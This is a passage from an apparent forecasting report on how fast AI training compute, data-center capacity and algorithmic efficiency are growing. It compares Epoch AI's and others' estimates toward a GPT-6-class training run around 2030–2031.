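Growth in the largest training run by any developer looks less encouraging. xAI's Grok 3 had already reached 4.6e26 FLOP in February 2025. If Astra is now the largest run, the record has grown by only about 1.5x to 2.4x a year since then. Some of this slowdown is because xAI was far ahead of its rivals in early 2025, and there could be no slowdown at all if a larger run is secret or has not been estimated. But at that rate, the largest run would still be well short of 2e29 FLOP at the end of the decade.

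OpenAI's next large run should help show which rate is the better guide. Huang said that 400,000 GPUs were coming online for Astra's successor, but he gave no date. With the same type of chip, run length and utilisation as Astra, they could perform 3.5e27 to 6.9e27 FLOP, which is 30 to 60 times less than a GPT-6-class run. A fourfold increase would keep OpenAI on course to reach a GPT-6-class run by the end of 2030 if it released the model by about the end of 2027.

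## Is data-center construction keeping pace with the projection?

The 400,000 GPUs that Huang announced for Astra's successor are a small part of the construction under way. By November 2026, the largest AI data center could have done a training run of about 1e28 FLOP in 100 days, one twentieth of a GPT-6-class run (2e29 FLOP). The capacity of the largest site was also growing at about the rate needed to make a GPT-6-class run possible by the end of 2030. It grew about 15-fold between September 2024 and November 2026, while the largest known training run grew only two- to fourfold between Grok 3 and Astra.

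### What the largest sites could train

In November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI), at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI measures site capacity by peak speed with 8-bit numbers, at which one H100 does about 2e15 FLOP/s. Colossus 2 therefore has a peak speed of 3e21 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it would run at 1.2e21 FLOP/s and perform 1e28 FLOP in 100 days. The table applies the same calculation to earlier record-holders and to Meta's Hyperion site, which should open fully by January 2028.

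| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) | Such sites needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 7e26 | 290 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 2e27 | 97 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 2.5e27 | 79 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 5e27 | 38 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million | 1e28 | 20 |
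| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 2.5e28 | 8 |

With 16-bit numbers, the runs each site could do would be half as large, so twice as many sites would be needed. Longer runs would reduce the number of sites proportionally. Over nine months, seven sites like Colossus 2 would be enough, or three like Hyperion.

These figures assume that a developer uses the whole site for one run, which is rare. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. But OpenAI may have come close with Astra. Epoch AI lists the Abilene site at about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 to late May 2026, equivalent to 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. If Astra was pre-trained that spring, it used nearly all the computing capacity OpenAI had running there.

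Abilene has since grown enough for the next step. Infobae calculates that 400,000 GPUs would fill about 5,600 racks and could occupy the entire Texas complex. At 140 kW per rack, the servers would draw about 780 MW, before cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Abilene could already supply 824 MW to its computing hardware in November. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the close match with 780 MW could be partly luck, and power capacity doesn't prove that OpenAI has installed all the chips. Still, a shortage of buildings doesn't seem to be keeping OpenAI from a run four times Astra's size.

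No announced site could complete a GPT-6-class run alone in a reasonable time. Of the sites Epoch AI tracks, the five with the largest planned size would together have about 9.1 GW for computing hardware by the end of 2028. If the unfinished sites get as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 does now or Hyperion is expected to, the five would hold about 14 to 17 million H100-equivalents. Working as one cluster, they could complete a run of 2e29 FLOP in roughly six to seven months. This won't happen, because the sites belong to several competing companies, but it shows roughly how much hardware the run needs.

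### The growth still needed

The next table compares the growth OpenAI needs, about 3.0x to 3.5x a year, with the rates Epoch AI has measured. The last column shows how large training runs would become at each rate, starting from an Astra-sized run.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5x | 9e29–1.8e30 |
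| Computing capacity of the largest site, since August 2024 | 3.3x | 1.5e29–3e29 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 4.5e28–9e28 |
| Power capacity of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3x | 3e28–6e28 |

Growth in site capacity most closely matches the required rate. Capacity has doubled every seven months, but this estimate is based on only ten record-holding data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and opening dates within their likely errors, 90% of the fitted rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. At 2.3x a year, the largest training run would reach only about 3e28 to 6e28 FLOP.

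Known plans also imply slower growth than the trend. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Going from Colossus 2's current 1.5 million H100-equivalents to Hyperion's planned 3.7 million would mean growth of about 2.2x a year. The trend implies about 5.3 million by January 2028, though Epoch AI considers Hyperion close enough to call it a return to trend.

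Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year. Dividing the 3.3x annual growth in computing capacity by 2.3x leaves about 1.4x a year from better chips. The last row of the table therefore understates what the sites could do. Newer chips also explain why New Carlisle, which has the most power of any site at 1,037 MW, has less computing capacity than Colossus 2, which has 946 MW.

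If developers link sites together, the world's supply of chips matters more than any one site. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in quarterly chip sales has slowed further after falling to 2.5x a year, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. More recent data look stronger. According to Epoch AI, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

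Even growth of 2.5x a year probably can't last until 2030. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at that rate the total would pass 1 billion in 2030. Even with the more efficient chips forecasters expect by then, a billion would draw more than 300 GW, over half the average output of all US power stations.

A GPT-6-class run needs far fewer chips than that. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, about 29 million H100-equivalents could finish it in 100 days. If the world had only 400 million in 2030, the run would use about 7% of them. Astra used a little over 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, so the leading developer would have to put about six times as large a share of the world's chips into one run. That seems possible but would be a big change.

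Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once frontier developers have taken over most other users' chips, further scaling would require the whole industry to build faster. That would take dramatic economic changes, since AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### The limit on run length

Longer runs supplied about a third of past growth in training compute, but the limit of about nine months leaves little room for more. The limit comes from a trade-off, since starting a month earlier adds a month of computation but means using chips and algorithms that are a month older. If L is the length of the run in years and g is the rate at which chips and algorithms together improve, the effective compute at a fixed finish date is proportional to:

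L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35x a year, for a combined gain of 4.05x. That makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts at 2x to 6x a year. At 2x, the best length is about 12 months, and at 6x it is less than six months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It estimated that runs would reach this limit in May 2027 if the past trend continued, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

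The formula also helps explain why recent runs have been much shorter, at a reported two to four months. The curve is quite flat near its peak, so extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months gives 2.6 times as much computation on the same chips but only 1.4 times as much effective compute by the finish date. A developer may well decide that this gain doesn't justify tying up its best cluster for another five months.

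Developers could still raise a run's raw FLOP by the full 2.6x by making it longer, but only once. Part of that gain would be lost because a longer run has to start earlier, when the developer has fewer chips. If OpenAI's GPT-6-class run lasted 8.6 months, its training cluster would have to grow by about 2.7x to 3.2x a year, compared with 3.0x to 3.5x for a run as long as Astra's. That is still somewhat above the 2.5x growth in chip sales.

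After the reserve is gone, growth has to come from more chips, faster chips or higher utilisation. Without the 1.4x a year that came from longer training runs, growth of 5x a year would be about 3.6x, barely more than OpenAI needs.

### A year-by-year schedule to 2031

The 2026 forecast that predicts a 15-fold data shortfall by 2031 also has a schedule for the largest pre-training runs, built up from chips and power, which trend lines leave out. The forecaster estimates how much power a leading developer will have and in most years assigns roughly a quarter to a third of it to one run. The schedule assumes that the run lasts three months, uses 8-bit numbers and achieves 40% utilisation.

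| Model year | Developer's total power, end of previous year | Power for the run | Chips | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | Nvidia H100 or Amazon Trainium 2 | 1.3e27 |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | Nvidia Blackwell | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Nvidia Blackwell | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Nvidia Rubin | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Nvidia Rubin | 1e29 |
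| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Nvidia Feynman | 2.2e29 |

The 2029 row shows how the calculation works. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs should draw about 225 kW, plus 10% for networking, so 5 GW can run about 20,000 racks, or 1.45 million GPUs. Each GPU should do 1.75e16 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the GPUs would together do 1e22 FLOP/s, or 8e28 FLOP in three months (about 7.9 million seconds).

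The early rows fit the evidence well. The 2026 figure falls within Astra's estimated range of 8.6e26 to 1.7e27 FLOP, although OpenAI used about 200 MW of Blackwell chips instead of 300 MW of older ones. Abilene now has about the power and hardware that the forecaster assumes for 2027. For 2028, Hyperion could do 2e28 FLOP in three months by itself if Meta finishes it on time. The last three rows are much less certain because the forecaster bases them on an outside estimate of the world's future AI compute and on assumptions about chips that Nvidia hasn't sold yet, including guesses about Feynman's speed and power draw.

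In this schedule, the largest training run grows about 4x a year through 2029, helped by the large jump from Blackwell to Rubin, but only about 1.7x a year from 2029 to 2031. One reason for the small increase in 2030 is that the newest systems would be used to serve very large models to users, leaving the older Rubin chips for training.

A GPT-6-class run arrives in early 2031, only slightly later than Epoch AI's original projection. Small changes to the assumptions could bring it forward. If the 2030 run lasted six months instead of three, it would reach 2e29 FLOP, and six months is well within the limit on run length. The schedule also leaves out reinforcement learning, which could as much as double the compute.

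The assumption about 8-bit numbers is riskier. Blackwell chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the forecaster expects Rubin chips to be 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If developers went back to 16-bit because their largest models trained badly with 8-bit numbers, the 2030 run would shrink from 1e29 to about 2.3e28 FLOP. So part of the projected growth comes from less precise arithmetic, which may improve the model less than the FLOP count suggests.

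*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a similar slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. In the 2026 schedule, growth falls from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to 0.2, which is nearly three times slower. Such a slowdown would make delays late in the decade harder to make up. A developer that has reached half the target needs six more months to double its training compute at 4x a year, but about 16 months at 1.7x.

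### How earlier forecasts have done

Hardware forecasts have mostly been accurate so far. In December 2025, Lee predicted that Colossus 2 would more than double the record for data-center computing capacity by the end of 2026. The record-holding site in Atlanta then had enough capacity for 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, and Colossus 2 now has enough for more than 90. Lee also expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough for over 225 a month by the end of 2027, which would take about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now expects that site to be complete in the second quarter of 2028. But a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million in November 2027, so Lee's forecast of the record could still be nearly right, though a different site would hold it.

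Another forecast was based on the computing speed of the largest training systems growing about 12-fold every two years. It had risen from 7e18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision in 2022 to 1e20 in 2024, and was expected to reach 1e21 in 2026 with 400,000 chips at Abilene. Judging by the site's power, the 2026 prediction was right almost to the month. On the same trend, the largest systems would reach 1.2e22 FLOP/s and draw 5 GW in 2028, though the forecaster thought this could happen later. No single site that Epoch AI tracks would have even half that much power in 2028, so a system of that size would have to span several.

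Forecasts of training runs have been less accurate. The best documented are from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected the world's supply of chips, the leading developer's share of them and the size of that developer's training runs.

| Forecast | Projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
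| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold |
| Leading developer's chips, average | 1 million in 2025, 4 million in 2026 | OpenAI had about 1.7 million around the end of 2025 |
| Run finished by May 2025 | 1e27 FLOP | largest known run reached about this size in 2026 |
| Run finished by February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | no known run this large by late 2026 |
| Run finished by March 2027 | 2e28 FLOP | 12 to 23 times Astra |

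Dean slightly underestimated the world's supply of AI chips and was roughly right about the leading developer's supply. However, he overestimated how much of its computing power the developer would use to train one model. For the run ending in February 2026, Dean assumed the company would use 40% of its chips, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents, for seven to eight months. Astra was trained on about 250,000 for roughly 100 days, a sixth as much chip time. OpenAI had enough chips for a much larger run but used most of them for other things.

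In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reached a similar verdict on the group's own scenario, estimating that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess, which it stressed was uncertain, was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about two and a half times the working figure for GPT-4.5, which suggests that this guess was a little too pessimistic. Even so, Grok 4's run was only half the size of the one that the scenario had finishing two months earlier.

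Aschenbrenner's simpler forecast, that raw compute would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, has held up better. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard with the same title as his essays, rates his forecast for effective compute as on track. It relies on a June 2025 audit that found individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line. Astra, released after the scorecard, allows a newer test of the raw-compute forecast. Three and a half years of growth at the forecast rate gives about 55 times GPT-4's compute, and Astra used an estimated 43 to 86 times. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 takes eight years, so the first GPT-6-class model would come out in spring 2031.

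## How fast do algorithms improve, and how is that measured?

Aschenbrenner's forecast also assumed that algorithms would become about 3.2 times as efficient each year. Researchers can't observe that rate directly, so they infer it from the improvement that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that remains after accounting for extra workers and machines. Any error in estimating compute or measuring performance therefore affects the inferred rate. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates range from 3x to 60x a year.

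### Less compute or better performance

Algorithmic gains are usually measured by how much compute they save. A new method that needs 1e24 FLOP to match the performance an old method reached with 3e24 FLOP has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new method and C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method and C FLOP. Most studies treat f as a constant, though the gain can depend on the size of the training run.

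The other definition measures how much better models get when training compute is held fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* converts this improvement into an equivalent compute saving, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among other GPT models. The result is an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

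The amount of compute a better algorithm is estimated to save depends on how steeply performance rises with compute. If ten times more compute barely raises a score, even a modest improvement from a better algorithm counts as a large saving in compute.

The second definition can also make progress look slow. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimates the best scores developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, so the best scores for a given amount of compute had changed little. In mathematical reasoning, those scores kept rising.

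### What counts as an algorithmic gain

The largest single change was probably the switch to the transformer from older designs such as LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the switch was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, with an interval of 3x to 46x. It also calculates that Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data reduces the compute needed for large runs by a factor of two to four. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a compute saving of about 2x to mixture-of-experts designs and at most 3x to better data selection, though they consider the data figure highly uncertain.

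Most other changes bring small gains. Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a small transformer one at a time, including the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch), and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. All the tested changes since the LSTM gave 7.9x together, while multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7x.

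Improvements in post-training also contribute to algorithmic progress, but most estimates capture them poorly because developers rarely publish how much compute post-training used. According to Epoch AI, a single post-training technique usually improves performance on the tasks it helps with by as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

Some improvements are already included in measures of training compute, so they should not also be counted as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, describes a hypothetical company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it moves to a larger cluster, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company's training compute already reflects this recovery, so calling it a 1.5x algorithmic gain and multiplying that by the growth in compute would count it twice. The same applies to software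 that lets a developer use the faster 8-bit arithmetic on a new chip. The essay suggests that a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may include this kind of double counting.

Falling prices are an even less reliable guide to algorithmic progress, because they also reflect cheaper hardware and smaller models built for low running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. For models with downloadable weights, algorithms account for a decline of about 3.2x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 6.8x.

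### A worked example

Andrej Karpathy's small language model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, about seven years after OpenAI trained GPT-2. Training it takes three hours on eight H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips perform:

8 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 10,800 seconds ≈ 3.5e19 FLOP

GPT-2 took about 2e21 FLOP, or 57 times as much. The yearly gain is the seventh root of 57, which is about 1.8x. Using another estimate for GPT-2, 4e21 FLOP, the gain is 2.0x a year.

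The saving in money is larger. According to Karpathy, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold drop. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* splits that drop into rough factors of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8x from better data. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which of these factors are counted.

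| What the rate includes | Gain over seven years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600x | 2.5x |
| Everything except cheaper hardware | 100x | 1.9x |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40x | 1.7x |
| Learning algorithms alone | 5x | 1.3x |

The breakdown is a guess, but the third row should match the FLOP comparison most closely, and 40x is fairly close to 57x. If the guess is roughly right, better data contributed more than better learning algorithms.

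### Fitting a scaling law to published models

A single pair of models can be unrepresentative, so researchers prefer to compare many. In an early estimate from 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. It had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

Ho and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2024. They started with the Chinchilla formula and let the value of each parameter (N) and training token (D) grow over time:

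loss = E + A/(N × e^(nt))^α + B/(D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, n is the yearly growth in how efficiently algorithms use parameters, and d is the yearly growth in how efficiently they use data. As before, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

A model trained one year after the reference date therefore performs like an older one with e^n times as many parameters and e^d times as many tokens. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the older model would have needed e^(n+d) times as much of it. The time for required compute to halve is:

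halving time = ln 2 / (n + d)

The researchers fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using data on how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by fitting each one to part of the data and testing how well it predicted the rest. Their preferred version sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

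"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from compute. Between 2014 and 2023, training compute grew about a million-fold and algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient, so compute accounts for a little under 60% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain half that large. It is also based on a slightly faster rate than the main result, since halving the compute required every 8.4 months for nine years gives only about 7,000x.

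A second calculation compares pairs of models and averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could have changed. It attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute. Algorithms explain 41% of the gain from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but only about 7% of the gain from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think algorithms' share fell mainly because compute grew so quickly after 2018, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

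The method has two serious weaknesses. Compute and algorithms improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the formula assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the paper, argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's 2026 review, Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, called the criticism potentially devastating. The review keeps the central estimate of 3x a year but gives a much wider interval, 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data.

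### One scale for many benchmarks

Predicting Wikipedia text says little about how well a model writes software, but harder benchmarks rarely stay useful for long. Within a year or two, the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

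score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and the parameter a sets its steepness for each benchmark. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores. The estimated capabilities are 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

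To measure algorithmic progress, they related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes, so b should be constant within each family. Among the most capable models of their time, b, and therefore capability at fixed compute, rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

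The saving is very sensitive to k, as the results for different groups of models show.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2x–10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x–10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x–50x |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x |

Llama 3.1 is the outlier. The researchers are suspicious of it but found no good reason to exclude it. The last row is based on far more data but is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Fitting one line through all of them therefore attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms. 6x seems a fair central estimate, but it is based on the slopes of only three families with four models each.

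### Small models that catch up

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly smaller models match older, larger ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, it takes the first model to reach that score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. It then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across scores was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 57x.

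Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6e24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8e23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. Before post-training, the two models have very similar scores. An 11-fold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to 11^(12/7.5), or about 46x, a year.

The results vary widely by index score. The rate was 2x a year at a score of 50 and 30,000x a year at a score of 45. The 30,000x rate overstates algorithmic progress because xAI's Grok 3, the first model to reach 45, used far more compute than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it about a week later. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the weighted average from 57x to 44x, while the median stays at 16x.

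In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable. But the critic predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold in the year to September 2026, which is not far from the 20-fold fall forecast in the analysis.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found both slow and fast rates of improvement in data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The efficiency gain shared by all developers was 7.5x between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5x a year. But the least compute that any major developer needed for a fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold from January 2023. With small developers included, it fell nearly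 8,000-fold. Those declines took at most 26 months, so the rates were at least about 6x and 63x a year.

How the models are selected explains much of the difference. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from one developer, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. The first model to reach a high score is often one whose developer spent heavily to set a record, while the later models on the line are chosen as the most efficient of many attempts. A line between them therefore reflects this spread in efficiency as well as progress over time.

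Catch-up rates are still the relevant ones for estimating how soon others can afford to copy a capability, but they can't plausibly hold for long. A capability that takes 1e25 FLOP today would take about 4e22 after five years of improvement at 3x a year. At 20x a year, it would take 3e18, which a single H100 could do in about two hours.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
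|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | progress shared by all developers | about 3.5x | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | the most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | overall guess, including post-training | 10x | 2x–50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | the cheapest model at each score | 16x–57x | 2x–30,000x |

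Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, explains some of the gap. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30x if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Because someone still has to train the large model first, distillation raises catch-up rates more than it raises the best available performance.

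The Rosetta Stone estimate is 5x with distilled models and 6x without them. This small difference may be poor evidence of how much distillation matters, because developers often don't disclose it. Synthetic data causes a similar problem when the compute used to generate it is missing from the total.

Some of the measured gain may come from training for the tests themselves. Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can collect training data that resembles them, or include the questions by accident. Newer models have had more opportunity for both. Epoch AI thinks estimates should be only slightly lower as a result, because models also improve on tasks that nobody trained them for.

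Post-training makes a larger difference. The 2024 estimate excludes it. Later estimates include the higher scores it produces but usually count only pre-training compute. Epoch AI credits the first reasoning models with a gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, a gain that would otherwise require about 28 times more compute, even though GPT-5 probably used less. Part of this gain comes from using more compute to run the model, because reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer. The smaller Qwen model, in its reasoning form, used about seven times as many tokens as the older one to complete the index.

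The estimates also depend on which abilities the scale covers. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5x to 11x. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models' knowledge of obscure facts with 1,400 questions, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. Among 100 open models of known size and date, newer ones scored no higher than older ones with the same number of parameters.

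*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposed that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows 11x a year. Li set out to test the limits of this rule. He accepts it for reasoning and following instructions, which a model can learn to do more compactly. But a model has to store a fact such as a founding date, because it can't work the date out from anything else. Capability per parameter is also a different measure from capability per FLOP. A developer can raise capability per parameter by training a small model on far more text, which may save no compute.

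### The rate for the largest runs

A forecast of the best models should use the rate of improvement at the frontier. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year on the Rosetta Stone scale, and better algorithms and data contributed about 0.30 of that, or slightly more than half.

Mertens and colleagues attribute a much larger share of performance to compute, 80% to 90% at the frontier. But they estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B with about 8e23 FLOP, so that growth implies about 4e27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, some 20 times the working figure of 2e26. If the lower figure is right, compute explains a smaller share of performance than they estimate.

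Progress at the frontier also seems to have sped up. In the Rosetta Stone data, capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 after it. If compute grew 5x a year throughout, it would have added 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. Attributing the rest to algorithms implies that they improved by about 1.6x a year before April 2024 and 12x a year after it. These rates are rough. Using the slopes from individual Llama families gives 6x to 62x for the later period, and the leading models' compute may have grown by less than 5x a year. The test for acceleration also has an average false positive rate of 38% on simulated data containing none. But Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in its capability index, which has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

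The evidence supports a rate of about 3x a year for pre-training, and a higher rate since 2024 when post-training is included. The higher rate may not last. A steady 3x a year plus a one-time tenfold gain from reasoning, spread over two years, would give about 9.5x a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10x. If that explains the higher rate, it would fall back to 3x once developers had finished adopting the new methods, unless they found another improvement of similar size.

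## Would algorithmic gains continue if compute growth slowed?

Algorithms would probably keep improving if compute growth slowed, but not as fast. Some of the most important algorithms save more compute in larger models, so part of the measured progress came from larger training runs. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms. Forecasters often multiply the growth in training compute by the growth in algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent, but they probably aren't. AI systems that do research could make up some of the loss, but the evidence for this so far comes from companies whose supply of chips was growing.

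Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, presents efficiency doublings as something developers must work for, but uses a formula with the usual assumption that the doubling rate doesn't depend on how many chips a developer has. The developer has the same physical resources every year, while the efficiency of its hardware and algorithms doubles at a fixed rate. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the developer accumulates about 350 times its starting compute over ten years, compared with 11 times if efficiency never improves.

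### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute treats better algorithms as a single multiplier on compute. Epoch AI points out that this works only if the old and new algorithms' lines are parallel on a graph of performance against compute, so that the new algorithm saves the same multiple of compute in small and large runs. Otherwise, the saving depends on the size of the run.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training language models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They compared LSTMs with a modern transformer and with a "retro" transformer, in which they replaced four modern components with early versions. For each design, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute, C:

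loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid on this text, and A is a constant. A larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. The value of α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

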